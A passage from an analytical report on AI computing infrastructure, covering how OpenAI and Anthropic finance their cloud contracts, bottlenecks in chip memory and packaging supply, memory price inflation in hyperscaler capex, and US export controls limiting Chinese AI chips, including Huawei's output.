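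Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have three months to refill a very large amount of capacity. A lender would give such a contract much less weight than a five-year one, so SpaceX has to rely more on its shareholders and other businesses for funding. SpaceX can also take the chips back for its own training runs.

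### Which commitments are firm

The table lists the labs' main contracts. The 2026 estimates for OpenAI's first four suppliers are Bernstein's, as reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The TensorWave figures come from *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

| Lab and supplier | Amount | Capacity | Length | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI – Oracle | about $300bn | – | usually 5–8 years | signed, exit terms unpublished |
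| OpenAI – Microsoft | about $250bn | – | usually 5–8 years | signed, exit terms unpublished |
| OpenAI – Amazon | about $138bn | – | usually 5–8 years | signed, exit terms unpublished |
| OpenAI – CoreWeave | up to $22.4bn | – | – | a ceiling, with no promised minimum |
| OpenAI – TensorWave | – | 457 MW | 6 years | signed |
| OpenAI – SB Energy, Ohio | – | 8–10 GW | 20 years | lease signed, a tenth due by 2028 |
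| Anthropic – Google | about $205bn | about 3.5 GW | 2027–2031 | minimum payments |
| Anthropic – Amazon | about $110bn | up to 5 GW | 10 years | minimum payments |
| Anthropic – SpaceXAI | up to $45bn | – | to May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic – Microsoft | $30bn | – | – | minimum payments |

The amounts for Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are inferred. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic at $248 billion. OpenAI's share is $138 billion, so Anthropic's is about $110 billion. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft together. Subtracting the amounts for Amazon, SpaceXAI and Microsoft leaves about $205 billion for Alphabet.

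Anthropic must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the computers. If it buys less from Google than it promised, it owes the shortfall in cash (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can still leave the non-cancelable deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

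OpenAI's obligations are harder to judge because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. Depending on those terms, a $300 billion contract could be as firm as Anthropic's or could let OpenAI leave at modest cost.

Bernstein points out that suppliers deliver capacity in batches and OpenAI pays as each batch opens. If a site opens a year late, OpenAI also starts paying for it a year late, which gives it longer to find the revenue. The developer, which may already be paying interest, bears most of the cost of the delay.

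### How fast revenue would have to grow

Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's disclosed contracts will cost a total of $614 billion by 2030 and another $184 billion in 2031, their most expensive year.

| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | $82bn | $102bn | $123bn | $143bn | $164bn | $184bn |

The 2026 figure is probably too high, since it is twice OpenAI's current yearly revenue. If the 2026 bill is smaller, later bills must be larger to reach the same total, so $123 billion may be too low for 2028.

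The yearly revenue growth OpenAI needs is (required revenue ÷ current revenue)^(1/n) − 1, where n is the number of years and current revenue is $40 billion, the third-quarter rate. The table shows the growth needed for revenue to equal the computing bill and for revenue to be twice the bill, which is roughly the ratio Anthropic achieved in the second quarter.

| Year | Revenue equal to the bill | Growth needed | Revenue twice the bill | Growth needed |
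|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $123bn | 75% a year | $246bn | 148% a year |
| 2031 | $184bn | 36% a year | $368bn | 56% a year |

The next two years are the hardest because the bills rise early. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the past year, so annual growth of 148 percent would be a slowdown. But OpenAI would have to sustain that rate until its revenue was about a third larger than that of Amazon's cloud business today.

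If OpenAI's revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $80 billion in 2027, $22 billion less than the company's computing bill, before paying salaries. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI could cover that $22 billion by selling less than 2 percent of the company. The gap is manageable while investors believe in OpenAI's growth, but if they stopped, the valuation would fall just when OpenAI needed to sell more shares.

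Anthropic's position looks easier. Its $671.5 billion of contracts would cost about $134 billion a year if they all ran for five years, and somewhat less because the Amazon deal lasts ten. Revenue would have to double from its third-quarter rate to match that bill, and double again to keep Anthropic's present ratio. At the third quarter's growth rate, revenue doubles in about six months. Anthropic could also pay the whole bill from its cash for a year and a half.

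Anthropic is vulnerable because its customers have committed to spend much less than it has. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. In June its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly a fortieth of the spending Anthropic can't cancel. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

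### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several companies that sell computing to the labs also own part of them. Microsoft reportedly holds 27 percent of OpenAI and is its largest cloud supplier, and Alphabet has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with TPUs. Critics say a supplier's own money comes back to it as sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is and encourages everyone to build more.

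Anthropic's deals show how large the effect could be. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which would run its work on Nvidia chips. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and agreed in April 2026 to invest another $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the recent deals, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the earlier Amazon figure.

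| Investors | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's promised spending | Investment as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia | up to $15bn | $30bn at Microsoft | up to 50% |
| Amazon | up to $33bn | about $110bn at Amazon | up to 30% |

Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon supplies the computing it promised. The facility closes 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or about May 2029.

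Suppliers say in response that customers use the capacity and earn money with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Berlin in October that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, and he used a figure of $40 billion a year for the revenue it brings in. Amazon's Andy Jassy makes the same argument for AWS.

Huang's figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It matches the price of contracts lasting three to six months, but prices on five-year contracts are between a quarter and just under half of that. It is also close to what labs pay for computing, which they can fund with investors' money. Evidence from outside the industry would be more convincing. After SpaceX's results, the analyst Craig Moffett argued that the buildout needs customers beyond technology companies, and SpaceX did not identify its AI customers' industries in its filing.

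Anthropic's accounts mostly support the suppliers' case. The company still holds about 93 percent of the money it raised before its listing, so sales have paid for most of its computing so far. The investments in the table equal only about 7 percent of its total contracts, though that figure excludes Alphabet's stake. The suppliers' case is weaker for OpenAI, which loses money and so relies on investors, including suppliers, to help pay its cloud bills.

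Nvidia also buys computing from companies that use its chips. Under a five-year contract, it pays IREN $18.2–18.7 million per megawatt of IT power a year, nearly twice what Microsoft pays IREN. Newer chips or rising prices may explain some of the difference. But the contract also gives IREN steady income to borrow against, which helps it buy more from Nvidia.

Tobias Adrian, an adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, worries instead that the investments link the companies so closely that lower profits at one could spread quickly to the others, even if demand is real. A small example came from the stock market on 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was nearer $50 billion than $70 billion. The two figures differed only in definition, but CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day, Oracle's 6 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent.

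Bernstein also expects specialist computing providers to come under pressure before the large clouds, but only once computing is less scarce.

### Labs with a parent company

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams don't need a lender to approve their plans. Alphabet and Meta could each pay the yearly cost of a 5 GW site with less than a third of their operating cash flow. The same cost would exceed OpenAI's entire yearly revenue.

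DeepMind also gets its computing at cost. Google's cloud business earns an operating profit of about 36% of sales. Anthropic's payments contribute to that profit, though Google probably earns a lower margin on such a large customer. Alphabet can also move chips between DeepMind and its cloud customers as demand changes. If its models do worse than expected, it can rent out capacity it had planned to use for training. Meta would find this harder because it has little cloud business.

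Having a parent company can also limit a lab. DeepMind competes for chips with search, YouTube and paying customers such as Anthropic, and Alphabet's shareholders have already punished the company for spending too much. An independent lab can sell shares to investors who want to bet on AI alone. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, almost as much as the $84.8 billion share sale that Alphabet announced in June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Google's fundraising could make Anthropic's lead short-lived. By the end of November, the two companies had similar amounts of new money, but only Alphabet had a large older business that could keep adding to it.

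### Smaller labs and sovereign funds

A lab without billions in sales can't offer the long contract that lenders want, so it must rent for short periods at high prices. At CoreWeave's short-term rate, 1 GW for 100 days would cost about $11 billion, compared with $2.3–2.9 billion for an owner. Few providers would have a gigawatt free to rent.

Renting a tenth of that, 100 MW, for 100 days is more realistic and would cost about $1.1 billion. At Abilene's efficiency, it would provide about 124,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the world's largest site had in September 2024. A well-funded smaller lab can therefore still train at the scale of the frontier two years ago. A five-year contract at Nscale's average price of $13.45 million per megawatt a year would give the lab the same computers all year round for about $1.3 billion a year, but it would have to commit $6.7 billion.

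Such a lab would probably need a hyperscaler as an investor or guarantor to train at today's frontier. The hyperscaler would gain a customer, and would usually want the lab to use its cloud or chips in return.

Sovereign funds have ample money but no leading lab of their own. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, bought shares in Anthropic when it co-led the company's $30 billion fundraising in February 2026. This gave it a share of the profits but no control over any cluster. MGX went further by joining Stargate as a partner in the data centres.

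A state-backed investor could also own a site outright. The largest funds could pay the $38 billion for 1 GW without a bank's approval. They would still need a tenant able to use the best chips and, for a site in the Gulf, American permission to import them. Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had trouble securing a tenant for a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. The project stalled in May 2026 after talks broke down over whether the Kenyan government would guarantee payments for its capacity.

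## Whether enough GPUs, TPUs and memory can be made

A company that can pay for a site must still get the chips, and in late 2026 the factories that make them have more orders than they can fill. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably in shortest supply, followed by advanced packaging and the most advanced logic wafers. Output is large enough for any one of the biggest buyers to equip a gigawatt site, but too small to fill all their orders.

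### From wafer to rack

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a processor, called logic dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other companies design, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Server makers install the finished chips in racks.

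Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts, so a late delivery leaves finished dies waiting.

| Step | Capacity | Planned growth | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers (for chips made in 2025) | four new 3-nanometre factories in 2027–2028 | years for a new factory |
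| HBM | $35bn of sales in 2025 | new SK hynix factory starting in 2027 | years for a new factory |
| Packaging | about 130,000 wafers a month (end of 2026) | at least 200,000 in 2027, 260,000 by 2028 | 7–9 months or more for new machines |

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC normally stops adding factories for a process once the process reaches its planned capacity, but it is adding more for 3-nanometre chips to meet demand. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that new 3-nanometre factories would start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. Capacity for the newer 2-nanometre process should more than double in 2027, although phone chips will use part of it.

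Memory makers are expanding too. SK hynix's M15X factory will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, according to a Korean account of the company's October earnings call (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Switching DRAM production to HBM is quicker than building a factory, but it leaves much less memory for everyone else. The AI news site The Decoder reports that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM.

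Packaging capacity has grown fastest. According to Epoch, TSMC could package 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the estimate for the end of 2026 and the plan for 2028. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which also gives the wait for new machines.

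A rack needs many parts besides GPUs, including CPUs, switches and optical links. An analyst on TSMC's October call said the lasers for those links were in short supply. AI agents have increased demand for CPUs, most of which TSMC also makes.

### Which part is scarcest

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic output. Epoch estimated how many chips each company sold or held in stock, calculated how much packaging, memory and logic those chips required, and compared the totals with world supply.

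Because the figure for logic was low, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They had few such rivals for packaging and HBM, so making more AI chips required more factories. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory had been the main limits on production.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in May. The four designers' share of packaging had fallen to 80–85 percent as TSMC expanded, and their share of logic was about 11 percent. They used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025. The data end in December 2025, so they can't show which part was scarcest in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* adds that the share the four don't use is only a rough guide to spare capacity, because it also includes other companies' purchases and errors in the model.

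Spare logic capacity has since shrunk. The Decoder cites SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's 12 percent, which also covers older 5-nanometre production. Some capacity could still come from phones, since moving a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

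Suppliers named different bottlenecks during 2026. In January, TSMC said its own wafer supply was the main limit on AI (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In July, TSMC's Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October, SK hynix said customers wanted more than twice the memory it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

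That demand figure may be inflated, since a worried customer can ask all three memory makers for the same supply. Wei warned of a similar problem at TSMC, where he believed each customer's forecast but not their total.

Customers' design choices suggest that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now a tighter limit than packaging. Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, plan to use HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12. The same number of memory dies then makes 50 percent more stacks, so a designer can build more chips with less memory in each. That would make little sense if packaging were the tighter limit, because every extra chip also needs packaging. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also argues that the main constraint has moved from packaging to HBM.

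Packaging is still tight, however. In September, Chen (2026) reported shortages of TSMC's 3nm and 2nm capacity and its CoWoS packaging (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In late October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

Memory will probably stay scarce the longest. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects memory to remain tight in 2028, partly because new factories take a long time to build and equip (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Both companies profit when customers fear a shortage, but both have also sold out, which is consistent with their forecasts.

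### Whether planned growth is enough

For the computing power of the AI chips sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each packaging wafer will have to provide more computing power, as the next table shows. The table assumes that packaging capacity rises steadily between the year-end estimates, reaching 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

| Year | Average wafers a month | Growth in packaging | Improvement needed per wafer |
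|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2027 | 165,000 | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 230,000 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |

Each year, more of the growth in computing power would have to come from better chips. The 2027 target looks plausible because Rubin is a new generation of chip made on a newer process. The 2028 target is harder to meet, and without another large improvement in chips, world AI computing power would grow less than 2.5-fold that year. Packaging from other companies could help, and Wei has welcomed a rival process called EMIB-T because it would let TSMC sell more logic wafers. A memory shortage could slow growth sooner.

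The largest training clusters could still grow on trend by taking a larger share of the supply, but that would leave less for the labs' other work and everyone else's services. Yicai reported that in October Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

### How many chips a gigawatt needs

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's current racks draw 120–142 kilowatts each. A site with 1 GW of IT power could run 7,000–8,300 of these racks, with 507,000–600,000 GPUs, if they used all of that power. Under Epoch AI's power ratios, separate switches and management computers use about an eighth of IT power, which reduces the range to 445,000–526,000 GPUs. Half a million is therefore a reasonable round number. With 288 GB each, as in Nvidia's B300, that many GPUs would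 need 144 million GB of HBM.

The share of a year's output that the site would need is different for packaging and logic. The packaging rows below assume 15 GPUs per wafer. For logic, SemiWiki, a semiconductor news website, estimates that a gigawatt needs "tens of thousands" of advanced wafers, and the table uses 50,000.

| Output | Needed for 1 GW | World or company total for a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
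| Packaging, 2026 | 33,000 wafers | 1.2 million | 2.8% |
| Packaging, 2028 | 33,000 wafers | 2.8 million | 1.2% |
| Advanced logic, 2025 | 50,000 wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | about 1.5% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | up to $26bn | $301bn | up to 9% |

The last row uses four times Nvidia's $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026. The $26 billion is Epoch's price for all of a site's servers and networking, some of which comes from other suppliers, so the true share is lower. The packaging shares could be too low for later sites, because fewer chip packages fit on a wafer as they get larger.

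A 5 GW site would take about 14 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity for 2026. A buyer could spread its orders over three years, but several companies are planning at that scale at the same time.

### GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Almost any company can rent Nvidia GPUs from a cloud provider, and those with enough money can buy them, subject to American export rules. Google and Amazon use their own chips mainly in their own data centres, so most other companies rent access to them.

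| Chip | How a lab gets it | Indication of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | buys it or rents from many clouds | $75.2bn of data-centre sales in one quarter |
| Google TPU | rents it from Google or makes a large direct deal | about $400bn of Anthropic's commitments |
| Amazon Trainium | rents it from AWS | 818,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle |

Nvidia has a clear lead, though these amounts cover different things. By the end of 2025 its chips accounted for more than 75 percent of the world's HBM use, up from about 45 percent at the start of 2024. Amazon's own chips were bringing in about $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Business Chief's *Big Tech Earnings* (2026), but that includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor that doesn't compete with GPUs.

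TPUs and Trainium chips face the same shortages as GPUs because they need the same kinds of wafers, memory and packaging. But they give Google and Amazon their own allocations of that supply. Chen reported in September that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's most advanced production.

A company that designs its own chips also avoids paying Nvidia's profit, which Bernstein put at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Some of the saving goes to design partners. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's partner for TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip as outside partners for Trainium. The company has to pay for design work and software even if the chip fails, so designing chips suits companies that will use very large numbers of them.

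A cheaper chip can still cost more per unit of computing power. Trainium2 at New Carlisle provides about 64 percent as much peak computing power per megawatt as the Nvidia chips at Abilene. If a gigawatt of Nvidia equipment and buildings costs $38 billion, a gigawatt of Trainium2 equipment and buildings would have to cost about $24 billion to offer the same peak computing power per dollar.

The $10 billion of profit in Bernstein's figures is about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so removing all of it would only lower the cost per gigawatt to $26 billion. Trainium2 therefore roughly breaks even at best on this measure. But the measure uses peak speed, which leaves out memory and networking, and newer Trainium chips may do better. For Amazon, a second source of chips and more bargaining power with Nvidia may be worth as much as the direct saving.

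### Who gets the scarce chips

Memory makers now sell much of their output years ahead. SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers, including major cloud companies. The contracts usually last five years, and together they cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits, and prices follow the market within an agreed range.

Samsung has signed similar contracts with 10 customers and is negotiating with 10 more. It wants such contracts to cover 60–70 percent of its capacity in 2030. Some customers make phones, cars or network equipment, so they have already reserved some of the memory that AI companies might have hoped to buy later.

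Epoch AI reported in May that major customers had offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the chips. A company can make that offer only if it can spend billions of dollars on memory it won't receive for years.

TSMC has less need for its customers' money, since it held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Its staff check the construction and power supply of American data centres to see whether customers will be able to use the chips they order or will have to store them. This favours companies with sites under construction, and it makes a large order from a company without a powered building less convincing.

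TSMC also keeps its prices lower than the shortage would allow. Wei told analysts that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold increase, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed. A supplier that holds prices down during a shortage has to choose among buyers in some other way, so an established relationship can help a buyer as much as a higher bid.

Suppliers may also want to avoid depending on one customer. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. The bank attributes the change to demand for processors that run AI agents and to TSMC's growing capacity.

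Nvidia reserves memory and packaging for its GPUs, then decides which customers get the GPUs. It became the only chip supplier for OpenAI's Ohio campus by promising to support the campus's value, so a single deal can include both credit and access to chips. Smaller labs without such support usually depend on what cloud companies will rent to them.

All of this helps the hyperscalers and the best-funded labs, because they can pay deposits, commit to five years of purchases and show suppliers that their buildings will be ready. Extra money does little to increase supply before 2028, because much of the new capacity takes years to open, so until then it mostly determines which buyers have to wait. Buyers with long contracts could end up paying above the market price if demand falls.

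### How much of the rise in capex is higher prices

The five hyperscalers' combined capex is on course to rise from about $430 billion in 2025 to about $800 billion in 2026. Part of that increase pays for higher prices, especially for memory. SK hynix's third-quarter revenue rose 328 percent from a year earlier, far more than its factories could have increased output.

Bajarin estimates that world sales of DRAM and flash memory will rise from about $235 billion in 2025 to $560 billion in 2026. SK hynix expects the industry to be able to meet about 25 percent more DRAM demand in 2027 than in 2026. If total memory output grew by the same 25 percent in 2026, it would be worth about $294 billion at 2025 prices. The other $266 billion would come from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products such as HBM.

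The effect on the hyperscalers depends on how much of this memory they buy, including the memory inside servers. Buying a third would cost them about $89 billion extra, or 24 percent of the rise in their capex, and buying half would cost $133 billion extra, or 36 percent. A reasonable estimate is that more expensive memory accounts for between a quarter and a third of the increase.

Higher packaging prices matter much less than higher memory prices. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025 and packaging 15 percent. The 20 percent rise in packaging prices that TSMC was reportedly considering would add 3 percent to component costs, while a doubling of memory prices would add 63 percent.

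Bajarin forecasts a much larger rise in the average price across all semiconductors, nearly 185 percent from 2025 to 2028, while the number of chips sold grows by only 25–30 percent. But this average counts an AI processor and a chip worth a few cents as one unit each, so it would rise as customers bought more AI processors even if no chip became more expensive. The forecast therefore doesn't show how much of the rise is inflation and how much is a change in what the industry makes.

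Most of the extra capex still appears to be buying more computing power. TSMC's average packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2026, growing about as much as the hyperscalers' spending. If the amount of computing power sold also grew 2.5-fold, in line with its trend, each dollar of capex bought about 35 percent more computing power than in 2025, despite the cost of memory.

Price rises should account for less of the growth in 2027 if Bajarin's forecast of $800–850 billion in memory sales is right. Another 25 percent increase in output would bring sales to $700 billion at constant prices. Higher prices and more expensive products would add the remaining $125 billion or so, less than half what they added in 2026.

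## Export controls and what Chinese companies can build

Chinese companies need the same scarce chips as everyone else, but American law bars them from buying the best ones, and the Chinese government limits imports of the ones they are allowed to buy. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could afford much more computing power than they can get. The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI has found have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

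### American rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls.

| Date | American action | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences for the fastest chips and for chipmaking tools | lose Nvidia's A100 and H100, buy the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | tighter limits on processing power | lose the A800 and H800, buy the slower H20 |
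| December 2024 | licences for high-bandwidth memory sold separately | Huawei loses legal access to new Korean memory |
| April 2025 | licences for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15 percent of sales | may buy the H20 again, but Beijing discourages it |
| January 2026 | case-by-case licences for the H200 | ten companies win approval |
| November 2026 | licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | lose most legal access to large rented clusters |

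The first rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), also covered goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. It applied to some chips made outside the United States, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips, until the 2023 rule barred those too.

Since 2023 the rules have measured chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the limit, has a TPP of about 2,400.

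The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. It has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and equivalent chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* puts the ceiling for this review at a total processing performance of 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer B200, at about 39,600. The rule also caps shipments to China at half the volume made for the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026).

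Direct exports of the chips from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they can be shipped to China (Covington, 2026). Nvidia therefore brings them into the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff, and then exports them.

### Beijing's limits on imports

Chinese customers received few of the H200s that the US government approved. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, after China began issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

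By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter to 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

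The chips in Hong Kong have the same peak computing performance as 600,000 H100s, a little less than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. They would need about 1 GW of electricity to run if they used as much per chip as Meta's Llama cluster. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that Hong Kong can't supply that much. For now, Beijing's import limits do more than American law to keep these chips out of use.

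### Whether money or chips run out first

Chinese internet companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance is private and publishes little about its spending, but the Financial Times reported its 2026 plan in December 2025.

| Company | Capex | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about $18bn a year | three-year pledge from 2025 |
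| ByteDance | about $23bn | plan for 2026 |
| Tencent | about $11bn | 2024 |
| Meta | $135–145bn | plan for 2026 |
| Five American hyperscalers | about $800bn | 2026 |

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have a combined capex of about $52 billion a year, around 6 or 7 percent of the American total. The Chinese figures are older, so the gap may have changed. At Epoch AI's price, a 1 GW site built over three years would cost $12.7 billion a year. That is about 55 percent of ByteDance's planned capex, 70 percent of Alibaba's and more than all of Tencent's. ByteDance and Alibaba could therefore each pay for one such site but, unlike Amazon or Alphabet, couldn't build several at once.

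They would struggle to get enough chips to fill even one. In November 2025 Tencent cut its capex forecast for the year, and its president, Martin Lau, attributed the change to the supply of AI chips. Huawei's estimated output of AI chips for 2026 would cost about $30 billion at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's best chip. The three companies' combined budgets would cover that, but other Chinese buyers want the same chips. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home is so strong (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

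### Huawei's output and its memory limit

Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, by SemiAnalysis's count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its 2026 output amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei put all those chips at one site, the site would rank third in the world by computing power, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene.

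Memory is the main limit on the number of chips. Epoch AI reached its total by estimating how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary low-power memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
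| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half the chips have no HBM, so they move data more slowly and suit only part of the work of answering users. Chips with foreign HBM provide about 40 percent of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. Chinese HBM alone is enough this year for chips equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output.

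Chinese HBM production is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from almost three times. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about a hundredfold, so if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise that to about 11 percent.

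Chinese AI chips improve slowly because export controls deny China the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC fits with the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei's older Ascend 910C, which has many logic dies made by TSMC, reaches about 76 percent of an H100's peak speed, while the newer Ascend 950 reaches only about half. Huawei probably gave the 950 smaller dies because large ones from SMIC too often have defects.

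### Horinger and other large Chinese sites

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the computers can use by counting and measuring the cooling units on each building and calculating how much heat these could remove. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had so little cooling. In the other two, they found four apparently complete buildings with room for 286 MW of IT power.

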